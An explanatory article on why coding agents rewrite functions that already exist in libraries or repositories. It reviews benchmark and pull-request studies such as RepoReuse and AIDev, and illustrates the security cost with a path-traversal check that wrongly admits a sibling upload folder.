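# Why coding models rewrite functions that already exist, and what that does to security and oversight

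## What it means to rewrite a vetted function

Software developers rarely write a program from scratch. Most of a program's work happens in functions, named pieces of code that take some input and return a result, and someone else has usually already written the common ones. A programmer who writes new code for a job that an available function already does is reimplementing that function. Language models that write code do this too. This affects security because a widely used function includes fixes for bugs that earlier users found, and a new version starts without those fixes.

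A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps until it finishes a task. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, budgets and instructions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, ran the same models in two different harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only run shell commands, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching, editing and writing files. An agent can only call a function it knows about, either from training or from searching with such tools.

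Human reviewers usually receive the finished work as a pull request, a proposed change shown as added and removed lines. They see the new code but not the old function it could have called, because that function did not change. Most projects also have unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

### Three places to look

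The function that a task needs may already exist in the standard library, the operating system, a third-party package or the project's own repository. A function counts as vetted if its behaviour has been tested through wide use, review, past security fixes or fuzzing (feeding a program masses of malformed input to make it fail). How much testing it has had depends heavily on which of these places it comes from.

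The standard library is the set of functions that ships with a programming language, including its wrappers for operating-system calls. Python's has a module called `pathlib` for handling file paths. Linux and similar systems also have `realpath()`, which turns a path into a single canonical form. Handling paths correctly takes more than editing text. SEI, the institute behind the CERT coding standard for C, calls it difficult because it requires an understanding of the underlying file system. Python's *pathlib* documentation gives an example. Since `..` means "the folder above", `foo/../bar` can be shortened to `bar` when `foo` is an ordinary folder. But if `foo` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another folder, and that folder is elsewhere, then `..` means the folder above that one, and the shortened path leads to the wrong file. So `pathlib` leaves the `..` in place until the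 caller tells it to follow the links.

A caller benefits from that knowledge without having it, and also gets a public record of edge cases and of what changed in each version. Maintainers also value code that has had long use. The developers of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, once split up the code behind a path-comparing function called `is_relative_to()`, then restored the old version, describing it in their commit message as "battle-tested".

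Nobody guarantees such a record for a dependency, a third-party package that a project installs and calls, so the project has to do some vetting of its own. *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (2020), which draws on interviews with 16 developers and a survey of 115, lists 26 technical, human and economic factors that developers weigh when they choose a library. Security vetting is narrower. In *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework for secure software development, the US standards agency NIST tells organisations to check packages regularly for publicly known vulnerabilities and make sure that somebody still maintains them. It also tells them to confirm each package's integrity, for instance through digital signatures, and to watch for changes of ownership.

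The caller here mainly inherits a way to receive corrections. When someone finds a flaw, a security advisory lists the package and the affected versions, and everyone who has installed it can upgrade. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2440* (2026) is the notice for a path-checking flaw in the Python package dbt-common. An advisory can't list a private rewrite of the same function because the rewrite has no package name.

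The evidence that a repository's function is sound comes from within the project. The function may have tests, other parts of the program already call it, colleagues have reviewed it, and it occasionally contains the fix for an old security hole. Even if few outsiders have read it, it can still reflect more knowledge of the problem than any other available version. The download manager pyload-ng is an example. According to Corgea's copy of the *pyload-ng* advisory, the developers had responded to an earlier flaw by adding a correct function, `is_within_directory()`, to the project's shared utilities. The code that unpacks tar archives, a few folders away, kept its own faulty check, so a crafted archive could still write files outside the intended folder.

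Many repository functions have had no real vetting, though, and measurements of reuse don't necessarily distinguish them from vetted ones. Ma and colleagues count a function as a target for reuse if it was in the original repository and their reference solution calls it. Meeting these criteria shows that the function suits the task. They rely on their choice of repositories, all mature and widely used Python libraries, for the function's quality.

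### Copies and rewrites

Researchers call a pair of similar code fragments a clone. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, cite studies that put duplicated code at about 5% to 20% of a software system, mostly from copying and pasting. A rewritten function is a different sort of duplicate, and the usual scheme of four types makes room for it. Take this function, which adds up a list of prices:

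```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s += p
    return s
```

Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, define a Type-1 clone as identical apart from white space, layout and comments. Paste `total` into another file, put the comment `# add up the basket` above the loop, and the pair is Type 1. A Type-2 clone may also have different names and literal values, so that `prices` becomes `costs`. A Type-3 clone differs by whole statements, say an extra line that skips refunds. In a Type-4 clone, also known as a semantic clone, the two fragments do the same or a similar job but look different:

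```python
def total(prices):
    return prices[0] + total(prices[1:]) if prices else 0
```

This version adds the first price to the total of the rest, and keeps calling itself until the list is empty. Python's built-in `sum()` does the same job as both versions, so both are reimplementations. The two are not quite equivalent, because with Python's default settings this one crashes once the list has about a thousand entries. The boundary of Type 4 is unclear in cases like this. Svajlenko and Roy leave open how similar two behaviours must be, and whether a bubble sort and a merge sort, which reach the same order by different methods, count as clones.

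Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect models to tend to produce Type 4 duplicates. People often copy and paste, which gives Type 1 or Type 2, whereas a model generates new text for the same logic. *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, 2010) points out that maintainers have to make a later change in every version, whether the duplicates were copied or written independently.

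For agents, Ma and colleagues use a more mechanical definition. An agent has reimplemented an existing function if its submission does not call that function but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls, not counting the language's built-ins. They apply the test only when the existing function calls at least three others. The test misses rewrites that do the same job in a quite different way, so it is probably better at catching close imitations than reinvention in general.

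### An upload folder

Suppose a website keeps its users' files in `/srv/uploads`, and each user supplies a file name. The program has to refuse any name that leads out of that folder. A program that fails to do so has a path traversal flaw, which has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-22*, in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Here are two versions of the check in Python:

```python
from pathlib import Path

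UPLOADS = Path("/srv/uploads")

def allowed_rewritten(name):
    path = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    return str(path).startswith("/srv/uploads")

def allowed_library(name):
    path = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    return path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS)
```

Both versions join the name to the folder and call `resolve()`, which makes the path absolute, follows symbolic links and removes any `..`. They differ on the last line. The rewritten check, half a line of code next to a library call that works well, turns the path into text and compares its first twelve characters with `/srv/uploads`. The library function compares whole folders. Python's documentation gives the equivalent expression as `u == p or u in p.parents`, which means the upload folder must be the path itself or one of the folders above it.

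Assume that none of the folders is itself a symbolic link, and try three names.

| Name supplied | Resolved path | Folders above the file | Rewritten check | Library check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a.txt` | `/srv/uploads/a.txt` | `/srv/uploads`, `/srv`, `/` | accepts | accepts |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/etc`, `/` | refuses | refuses |
| `../uploads_old/keys.txt` | `/srv/uploads_old/keys.txt` | `/srv/uploads_old`, `/srv`, `/` | accepts | refuses |

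The path `../../etc/passwd` goes up two levels from `/srv/uploads` to the root of the file system, then down to `/etc/passwd`, the file where Unix systems list their accounts. This result doesn't begin with `/srv/uploads`, so even the crude comparison rejects it. The path `../uploads_old/keys.txt` goes up only one level, to `/srv`, then down into a sibling folder whose name also begins with `uploads`. The result is `/srv/uploads_old/keys.txt`. The rewritten check compares only the first twelve characters, which are `/srv/uploads`, so it gives the user access to the file.

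If a programmer writes two unit tests, one for an ordinary file and one for the textbook attack, both versions will pass, so training a model on those results would reward both equally. Adding a trailing slash fixes the rewrite, because the sibling folder doesn't match `/srv/uploads/`.

The library function also has to be used with care. `is_relative_to()` works on the text of the path and doesn't treat `..` specially, so without calling `resolve()` first, it would accept `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`. MITRE gives a Java example of the same mistake in hand-written code. The code checks whether a path starts with `/safe_dir/`, including the trailing slash, but it accepts `/safe_dir/../important.dat` because it doesn't resolve the path first. MITRE recommends using the built-in function that produces the canonical path, together with a "vetted library or framework" that prevents the weakness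 or makes it easier to avoid.

An attacker who can swap a folder for a symbolic link between the check and the opening of the file gets past both versions, even when the function is called correctly. The programming language Go has a standard-library tool, `os.Root`, that confines file access to one folder. According to Snyk's *Safe Path Handling*, Python's standard library has no equivalent.

### Programmers do it too

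The sibling-folder mistake was in pip, the program that installs Python packages, from 2019 until early 2026. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like "os.path.commonprefix()"*, traces it to a check that called `os.path.commonprefix()`. That function is in Python's module for paths, but it compares text one character at a time, just as the rewritten upload check does. The harm in pip was limited because an attacker could not normally overwrite executable files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1703* (2026). Larson's patch for pip replaced that call with one to `commonpath()`, which compares whole path segments, and added two lines of tests. By then, the security company Trellix had sent out an almost identical faulty function, apparently copied from pip, in over 61,000 pull requests as part of a campaign to repair a different Python flaw.

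This case complicates any simple rule in favour of reuse, because pip's developers did call the standard library. `commonprefix()` had been in it since at least 1991, and a note in the documentation had described the function's odd behaviour since 2002. It worked as documented but was the wrong function for the job. Vetting therefore applies to a function in a particular use. NIST's guidance on third-party components similarly recommends reviewing each one in the context of its expected use, and again before putting it to a substantially different one.

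Researchers were studying reimplemented library functions before coding models existed. Kawrykow and Robillard (2009), in *Improving API Usage through Automatic Detection of Redundant Code*, built a tool to find code that imitates a library method without calling it. Sun, Khoo and Zhang, in *Graph-based Detection of Library API Imitations*, then tried a different technique on the same ten open-source Java projects. Their tool traces how data moves through a library method and looks for the same flows in the code that uses the library. It found 313 true imitations of methods from libraries that the code had explicitly imported, and on average, 82% of its reports were correct. In JBoss, a Java application server, a developer had twice written code to check whether a list was missing or empty, although the library's `hasAdvices()` does the same check. Calling it would have saved two method calls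 and two rounds of locking.

According to Sun and colleagues, programmers rewrite library functions because they don't know the library well, don't know everything in it, or get lost in its size. Library functions often contain checks for missing values, tests of preconditions and error handlers, and it was not unusual for the rewritten versions to lack them. The researchers therefore removed these from the library code before comparing, because their tool would otherwise have missed real imitations.

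Developers sometimes write their own code even when they know a library exists for the job. *Why Reinventing the Wheels?*, by Xu, An and colleagues, studied developers who had imported a library and then replaced it with their own code.

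## How often agents rewrite functions that the repository already has

Counting how often an agent rewrites a function it could have called requires a list of the existing functions that fit the task, which ordinary repositories don't provide. For their benchmark RepoReuse (September 2026), Ma and colleagues started with groups of existing functions and had a model write programming tasks that those functions would partly solve. RepoReuse is the most direct evidence so far on whether agents reuse a project's own code.

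### How the benchmark works

A program first maps which functions in a repository call which others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then starts from an internal function and follows the map one call at a time until it has collected a few functions that could plausibly serve a single task. The model writes a description of the wanted behaviour, a reference solution that calls the collected functions, and a set of test inputs. The description never names the functions, because an agent could then find them with a text search. Running the reference solution on the inputs gives the expected outputs. Before a task enters the benchmark, automatic checks confirm that the reference solution passes the tests and calls the collected functions, and that an empty solution fails.

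The 75 tasks use five mature Python libraries, including seaborn, a package for drawing statistical charts. Each task has five successive turns. In each turn, the agent receives a new requirement and writes a new file with three functions, and about 11 hidden tests check them. The files stay in the repository, so from turn 2 onwards the agent can build on its own earlier work as well as on the library. It starts each turn in a fresh session with no memory of the previous ones, but it gets a note that lists the functions it wrote earlier and describes how each one behaves. From turn 2, the reference solution calls on average 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns.

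Parts of this set-up probably make reuse harder than it is in ordinary work. Ma and colleagues deleted the repository's version history and tests so that agents couldn't find answers there, but tests are also a good place to learn what an internal function does. They also instructed the task-writing model to avoid any task that an agent could solve from the documentation alone. But every agent had instructions to look for existing modules and "find and reuse them where it makes sense", and agents would presumably reuse less without that hint.

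The scoring starts from the existing functions that the reference solution uses, known as targets. Write $T_t^{\text{repo}}$ for the targets at turn $t$ that come from the original library, $T_t^{\text{self}}$ for those that the agent wrote in earlier turns, and $s_t$ for the file it submits. The reuse rate is the share of targets that the submission calls, with a separate figure for each set:

$$\text{reuse}(t) = \frac{|\{f \in T_t : s_t \text{ calls } f\}|}{|T_t|}$$

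Only a direct call counts. If the agent calls some other function that calls the target in turn, it gets no credit. Recall is the same fraction for reading:

$$\text{recall}(t) = \frac{|\{f \in T_t : \text{the agent reads } f \text{ in turn } t\}|}{|T_t|}$$

An agent has read a target if it opened at least one line of the target's source code during that turn. Comparing how often agents read targets with how often they call them helps show whether they failed to find the existing functions. An agent that never opened a function it failed to call may not have found it, but an agent that opened the function and still wrote its own code had found it.

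An agent can also bypass a target without duplicating it, by solving the task some other way, so a separate count of rewrites uses the 80% rule described earlier. If a target calls five functions, for instance, a submission that calls four of them but not the target itself is a reimplementation. Let $R_{c,i}$ be the set of targets that the agent reimplemented at turn $i$ of chain $c$. The duplicated-chain rate is the share of all chains $C$ that contain at least one reimplementation so far:

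$$C_{\text{dup}}(t) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, i \le t : R_{c,i} \neq \emptyset\right]$$

The term after the sum sign is 1 if chain $c$ has a reimplementation by turn $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The rate can't fall between turns, because a duplicate stays in the repository once the agent adds it.

### What the agents reused

Ma and colleagues ran four models in each of the two harnesses, for 3,000 turns in all. The table gives percentages, which are averages over the turns in every column but the last.

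| Harness | Model | Library reuse | Reuse of own code | Library recall | Turns with all tests passed | Duplicated chains by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8 | 71.1 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8 | 84.2 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 33.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9 | 67.7 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 55.3 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
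| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6 | 67.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7 | 86.4 | 61.4 | 72.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5 | 67.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 69.3 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 56.1 | 73.7 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 50.7 |

The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, still missed 24.3% of the library targets and 13.6% of its own earlier functions. Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the library targets in both harnesses. The model mattered much more than the harness. Switching harnesses changed a model's library reuse by at most seven points, while the best and worst models differed by 20 points in mini-SWE-agent and 25 in OpenCode.

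An agent can miss a target without rewriting it, because the reference solution is only one good way of doing the task and the agent may find another that relies on different library functions. The 80% rule is stricter and detects much less rewriting. A chain offers the agent around 18 targets over its five turns, and in about half of the chains the rule detected no rewriting. The rule skips targets that call few other functions, so it undercounts. The true rate of rewriting is probably somewhere between the two measures, and the benchmark doesn't allow a much narrower estimate.

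Agents were more likely to call a library function if they had read it, and the combinations of model and harness that read the most code generally found the most targets. But GPT-5.6 Terra opened 1,150 lines per turn in mini-SWE-agent and 479 in OpenCode, yet its library reuse differed by only about one point. The models that reused more also passed more tests, but this doesn't show that reuse makes code more correct, because a stronger model could be better at both.

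### From the first turn to the fifth

On average, agents read 83.6% of the library targets at turn 1 and 35.4% at turn 5. Reuse fell much less, from 64.5% to 61.2%, averaged over the eight combinations. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up the calls from their own earlier files, which already used the same functions or showed how to use them. This shortcut is sensible as long as the earlier call was right, but it doesn't help an agent find a library function that none of its earlier files mention.

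The agents showed the opposite pattern with their own code. They read nearly all of their earlier functions in every turn (at least 98.9% in every combination), but the share they called fell from 83.9% at turn 2 to 69.1% at turn 5. The reading figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the note told the agents which files to open and reading one line was enough to count. Still, it's hard to blame the decline on the agents not knowing that the functions existed, since the note listed them and encouraged the agents to use them.

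Some of these refusals may have been good judgement. In six of the eight combinations, the agent passed all the tests in fewer than half of its turns, so many of its earlier functions were presumably faulty and reasonable to replace. RepoReuse doesn't separate these cases from the rest. Duplicating a function the agent wrote in an earlier turn is also mainly a maintenance problem, not a security one, because only the agent has used or reviewed that function. The library figures better show how often an agent passes over code that people have tested, although these libraries are for work such as scientific computing and charts, and few of their functions guard against an attacker.

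The share of chains with a duplicate rose from 13.8% at turn 1 to 50.8% at turn 5. This looks like a sharp deterioration, but most of it is accumulation. If every turn had the same 13.8% chance of producing a first duplicate, independently of the others, then after five turns the share would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 0.52$$

or 52%, almost exactly the observed figure. So the agents don't seem to have become more prone to rewriting as the chain went on. They kept doing it at roughly the same rate, and nothing in the process removed the results. Pass rates barely moved over the same turns, which means that someone who watched only the tests would have seen no sign of the duplicates.

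In one chain on seaborn, for example, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups()` at turn 4 to subtract the group average from each number in a column. At turn 5 the task was to summarise such centred values by category. The agent read its turn-4 code, then wrote the grouping and centring again from scratch in a 262-line file. The reference solution calls the turn-4 function and is 68 lines long. Both pass all ten tests. The agent may have rewritten the code because the turn-4 function returns nested tuples, which are awkward to calculate with. A human developer might have split that function in two and called the useful half from both places, but the benchmark's instructions forbade changes to existing files.

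### What the agent knows about its earlier work

In all these results, the agent had a note about its earlier functions. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode without one. The earlier files were in the repository in every condition. The conditions differed only in the text the agent received from turn 2 onwards: nothing about earlier turns, the usual list of interfaces (each function's name, inputs, return value and behaviour), or the complete source code of every earlier file.

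| Note about earlier work | Reuse of own code | Library recall | Tests passed | Duplicated chains by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

Giving the model a list of interfaces more than doubled its reuse of its own code. Giving it the full source worked no better than giving it nothing, although the source contained strictly more information about what the functions do. When the model could see the source, it tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing it.

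Ma and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. The list of interfaces came with the sentence "You are encouraged to reuse their public interfaces", but the source code came with no such encouragement. It appeared under a heading about exact source files from earlier rounds, along with byte counts and checksums, and a model could easily take that for a record of past work. Every condition included the general hint about reusing existing modules, so even the model with no note had some encouragement. But we can't tell how much of the 38-point gap comes from the short format and how much from the extra sentence. Two more runs, one adding the sentence to the source code and one removing it from the list, would separate the two effects.

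However, the model opened 13.5 files per turn with the note and 27.7 without it, and it called 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. Apparently, a model with a list of its own functions searches less for functions written by others. For security, this drawback outweighs the note's benefit, because the library's functions are the ones with a history of use.

Outside the benchmark, an agent often starts work without a list of what earlier sessions produced, so the main results for agents' own code describe fairly favourable conditions. At least for Qwen3.7-plus, the 30.0% figure may be closer to what happens in a repository where nobody keeps such a list.

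### Other models and other code

Ma and colleagues mark their paper as work in progress, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiment. None of the four models comes from Anthropic or Google, and their results differ so much that newer models may well do better. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash beat GPT-5.6 Terra on every measure of reuse, even though Terra might have had an advantage because a model from its family wrote the tasks and reference solutions.

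Related benchmarks find similar problems, though they don't measure reuse in the same way. In SlopCodeBench, which Ma and colleagues cite, redundancy also rises as agents keep extending their own programs. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and tools on 21 small C++ repositories. Each case has ordinary tests for behaviour and hidden checks on code structure. One example asks for an addition function that handles several types of number. A single template that covers all the types passes both, while a separate version for each type passes the tests but fails the structural check, because every new type needs another copy.

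Of the 483 results, 64 behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. On average, the systems passed 36.2% of cases outright, or about 175 results, so a little over a quarter of the edits that worked had a structural fault. But reuse is only one of the nine qualities that these checks cover, and the agents did worst at dividing up responsibilities and managing dependencies between parts of the program.

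The closest thing to a replication is a test by DesignVerse, a Romanian start-up with a product to sell, described in Constantin (2026), *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*. DesignVerse tested two widely used coding agents, which it doesn't name, on 15 private codebases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defence. Each codebase has more than a million lines and is at least 15 years old, and most are in Ada, C++ or COBOL. The agents had full access to the code but no extra guidance, and they used the firms' internal components 55% to 59% of the time.

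This is close to the middle of the RepoReuse range, even though the code is very different from a popular Python library. Some of the agreement may be luck, because DesignVerse counted a task as a failure if the agent invented an interface or chose a public library over an internal one, and neither is the same as rewriting a function. DesignVerse's own system scored 92%, but it ran on a different model and looked up the client's code and documents before each call. The company's chief executive told Constantin that this wasn't a comparison of one model with and without context, so the figure for the two ordinary agents is more useful than the difference between their score and the system's.

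### Duplicates in real pull requests

Benchmarks show what agents do on tasks designed to have reusable parts. Huang and colleagues looked for the same habit in pull requests on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They selected Python repositories with more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. This gave them 3,858 pull requests by agents and people. Comparing functions takes a lot of computing, so they measured redundancy only in the 617 pull requests from one repository, crewAI.

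They used a model called CodeSage-Large to turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that functions with similar jobs get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a measure of similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. Let $F_{\text{base}}$ be the functions in the repository before the change and $F_{\text{new}}$ the ones that the pull request adds, leaving out functions that the author only moved or renamed. The pull request's score is the closest match between any new function and any old one:

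$$\text{MRS} = \max_{f \in F_{\text{new}}} \; \max_{g \in F_{\text{base}}} \cos(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g))$$

Agents' pull requests scored 0.2867 on average and people's 0.1532, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Low scores were about equally common in both groups. The difference came from mid-range scores, between 0.3 and 0.8, where the new function resembles an old one without being a copy. This fits the researchers' expectation that models mostly produce Type-4 clones.

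The score measures similarity, so 0.2867 doesn't mean that 28.67% of the code is redundant. Huang and colleagues set no threshold above which a function counts as a duplicate, and two functions can also have similar vectors because they follow the same house style or call the same interface. Since the score is a maximum, a pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match instead of one. If agents add more functions per pull request than people do, they will score higher even if each function is as original as a person's.

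The size of pull requests varies a lot between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five agents and found that the median pull request from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, changed 495 lines, far more than the others. The agents also differed in how deeply they nested their code and how much they commented it, which suggests that agent code is too varied to describe with a single average. The result from crewAI would be much more convincing if it held for each agent separately, comparing pull requests of equal size.

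Huang and colleagues also studied reviewers' comments on these changes, using a language model trained to recognise emotions in English text to classify them as neutral or as one of six basic emotions. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible, and so miss the redundancy.

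That is possible, but the data don't show it. The comments come from the whole set of Python repositories and the redundancy scores from crewAI alone, so the study never checks whether reviewers were friendly towards the pull requests that contained duplicates. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine. A reviewer can point out a duplicate in a neutral tone, so comments that direct the author to existing code would be better evidence than the tone of the discussion.

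Uchoa, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on Code Clone Lifecycles in Pull Requests*, used the same AIDev collection to look for more literal duplicates. They examined 7,851 accepted agent pull requests in Python, C#, Java and Ruby. Their detector, NiCad, compares the text of functions and reports pairs that are at least six lines long and at least 70% similar. It finds clones of Types 1 to 3, and the study excluded Type 4.

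The clone detector NiCad found 28,425 clones, or 2,910 after removing repeats of the same clone across commits (saved steps in the work on a pull request). These were in 497 pull requests, 6.3% of the total. Three researchers checked a sample of 227 by hand and confirmed that 214 were real clones. Of these, 29% were exact copies, 25% had changed names or types, and 46% had changed statements. Uchoa and colleagues conclude that agents largely resemble human developers in this respect, apart from a somewhat higher share of copies with changed names. They base this on earlier work about people's pull requests because they did not collect their own human sample.

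The two studies look for different things, so this result need not contradict the near doubling in crewAI. NiCad would miss most of what CodeSage-Large picks up, and if agents mainly rewrite functions rather than copy them, a text-based detector should find a fairly ordinary amount of duplication in their code. NiCad also counts pairs of new functions that resemble each other, even when the old code had nothing to reuse. The true rate at which agents rewrite existing functions could therefore be higher or lower than 6.3%.

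Uchoa and colleagues also followed the clones through each pull request. Among clones that appeared in several commits, 77.8% in Python and 81.4% in C# remained in the final version and entered the project. For those that appeared in only one commit, the figures were 42.5% and 39.5%. This difference partly follows from the definitions, because a clone present in most of the commits is more likely to be present in the last one. Still, the figures show that review often failed to remove these clones, even though they are the easiest kind to detect. Some were probably harmless, particularly in Java, where frameworks often require nearly identical blocks of code.

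### Trends across millions of changes

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) summarises GitClear and GitKraken's analysis of 623 million code changes between 2023 and 2026. GitKraken makes tools for working with code histories. Duplication, defined as at least five meaningful lines in a row that repeat other code, rose by 81%. The share of changes that move existing code fell by 70%, and the number of calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%. Revisions to code more than a year old fell by 74%.

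Of these figures, the 35% fall in calls is the closest to a reuse rate. The 70% fall in moved code doesn't measure whether new code calls existing code, although LeadDev presents it as a decline in reuse too. Developers often move code when they turn it into a shared function, so the fall may mean that they are tidying up less. The duplication figure is based on repeated lines, so it leaves out functions that a model has rewritten in its own way.

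The decline started before coding agents were common. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* cites an earlier report on 211 million lines, in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10%, and copied code rose from 8% to 18%. LeadDev's 2025 article on the same data reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks that duplicate neighbouring code. The eightfold increase, the rise from 8% to 18% and the rise of 81% may all be accurate because they cover different years and units, but anyone quoting one should specify both. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication in the latest data had not increased as much as before.

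GitClear sells code analytics, so it benefits commercially if companies think they need to monitor code quality. Its trends are also correlations over time. About a quarter of the commits in the 2026 analysis were AI-assisted. If the rest duplicated code at the old rate and AI-assisted commits were of ordinary size, the AI-assisted commits would need to contain more than four times as much duplication as the others to raise the total by 81%. The ratio in crewAI was less than two. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap suggests that AI-assisted commits are larger, that GitClear's method misses many of them, or that something besides AI has changed.

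GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* warns that the link between AI use and developers' output may not be causal, because start-ups adopt AI earlier than large companies and have less old code, and heavy users look like senior engineers who would be productive anyway. The same caution applies to duplication, since a team with little old code has less to reuse or revise, whatever tools it uses.

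Comparing agents and people within a single project removes some of these differences, but the answer still depends on the project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) tracked how soon developers modify lines after adding them. In one repository, they modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines that people had written alone. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the 73% was based on only 30 lines. A more consistent result was that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code, so when a function and its duplicate both need a fix, a person will usually have to know that both exist.

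## How often agents avoid standard and third-party libraries

There is much less evidence about libraries than about functions in the agent's own repository, because researchers rarely know which library function the agent should have called. RepoReuse had a reference solution for every task, and Huang and colleagues could compare each new function with everything already in crewAI. Researchers who study library use in ordinary code have no reference solutions, and there are far too many libraries to compare against. Python's public package index alone holds nearly 900,000 projects, according to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026). Most researchers have therefore counted import statements instead, the lines that make a library available to the rest of a file.

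### Imports in 26,760 pull requests

The largest such count comes from Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They searched 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev collection, written by five coding agents in repositories with more than 100 stars, for added imports and for new entries in the files where projects list their dependencies. The table gives the percentage of pull requests that added at least one import and the percentage that added at least one dependency entry. The TypeScript figures include JavaScript.

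| Language | Pull requests | Any library import | Standard-library import | Third-party import | New dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 7,480 | 40.0 | 11.1 | 38.1 | 0.1 |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 2.8 |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 6.1 |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 1.3 |

Go lowers the overall share of pull requests that import a library. Without Go, the share is 39.7%. Go accounts for 38% of the pull requests, but these come from only 242 repositories, so a few busy projects may have a large effect. That is about 42 pull requests per repository, compared with about nine for TypeScript.

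None of these figures shows that agents underuse libraries, because nobody knows what percentage of the pull requests needed a newly imported library. If 30% did, agents imported one nearly every time they needed it, but if 60% did, they missed about half of their chances. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that without a baseline it is hard to tell whether their rates mean overuse, underuse or neither. Counting imports in people's pull requests would give a useful comparison, but not a correct rate, since people rewrite library functions too.

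Imports are also a poor guide to what the code calls. Twist and Zhang count only the imports that an agent adds, because imports already in the file don't reflect the agent's preferences. An agent can therefore call ten functions from a module that the file already imports without raising the count. Built-in functions such as Python's `sum()` need no import. Import counts can also overstate library use. In the upload-folder example, the rewritten check and the library check both rely on the same import from `pathlib`, so both would count as library use.

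The 1.3% for new dependencies looks more like avoidance. Of the 5,823 pull requests that imported a third-party package, at most 345, or 6%, added one to the project's list of dependencies. In TypeScript, 2,847 pull requests imported a third-party package and only nine added one to the list, so few that the search may have missed some. Agents evidently use packages often, but nearly always ones that the project already lists or that the agents left off the list.

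Those 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, about six each, and much of the variety comes from a few that set up whole new projects. Many of the most common additions are testing and development tools. Agents therefore probably add a package to an existing program to avoid writing the code themselves even less often than the 1.3% figure suggests.

Twist and Zhang contrast this with human programmers, who often add packages in ecosystems such as TypeScript's, and suggest that agents may add fewer because they have trouble installing them. But Twist and Zhang didn't count how often people added packages to the same repositories. An established project seldom needs another package to fix a bug, and it may refuse one for security reasons. Security is partly why Ding and Stevens deliberately used models to write replacements for popular packages.

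### Which libraries models import

In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to six models from 2024. The models' code imported 87 different libraries, of which 54% were third-party packages and 41.4% belonged to the standard library. The researchers couldn't automatically classify the remaining 4.6%, mostly because some packages have different names for importing and installing.

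They conclude that models favour third-party packages over the standard library, but they count each library only once, however often it appears, so their figures don't support this. If all 672 answers had imported the standard module `json` and one had also imported the numerical package NumPy, the figures would have been 50% standard and 50% third-party. Some of the questions also ask about a particular package, which influences the choice.

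The count doesn't include code that models write in place of a library either, because it is based on import statements. GPT-4 Turbo used 64 different libraries and O1 Preview used 46. O1 Preview may have written more of its own code, or it may have reused the same libraries more often.

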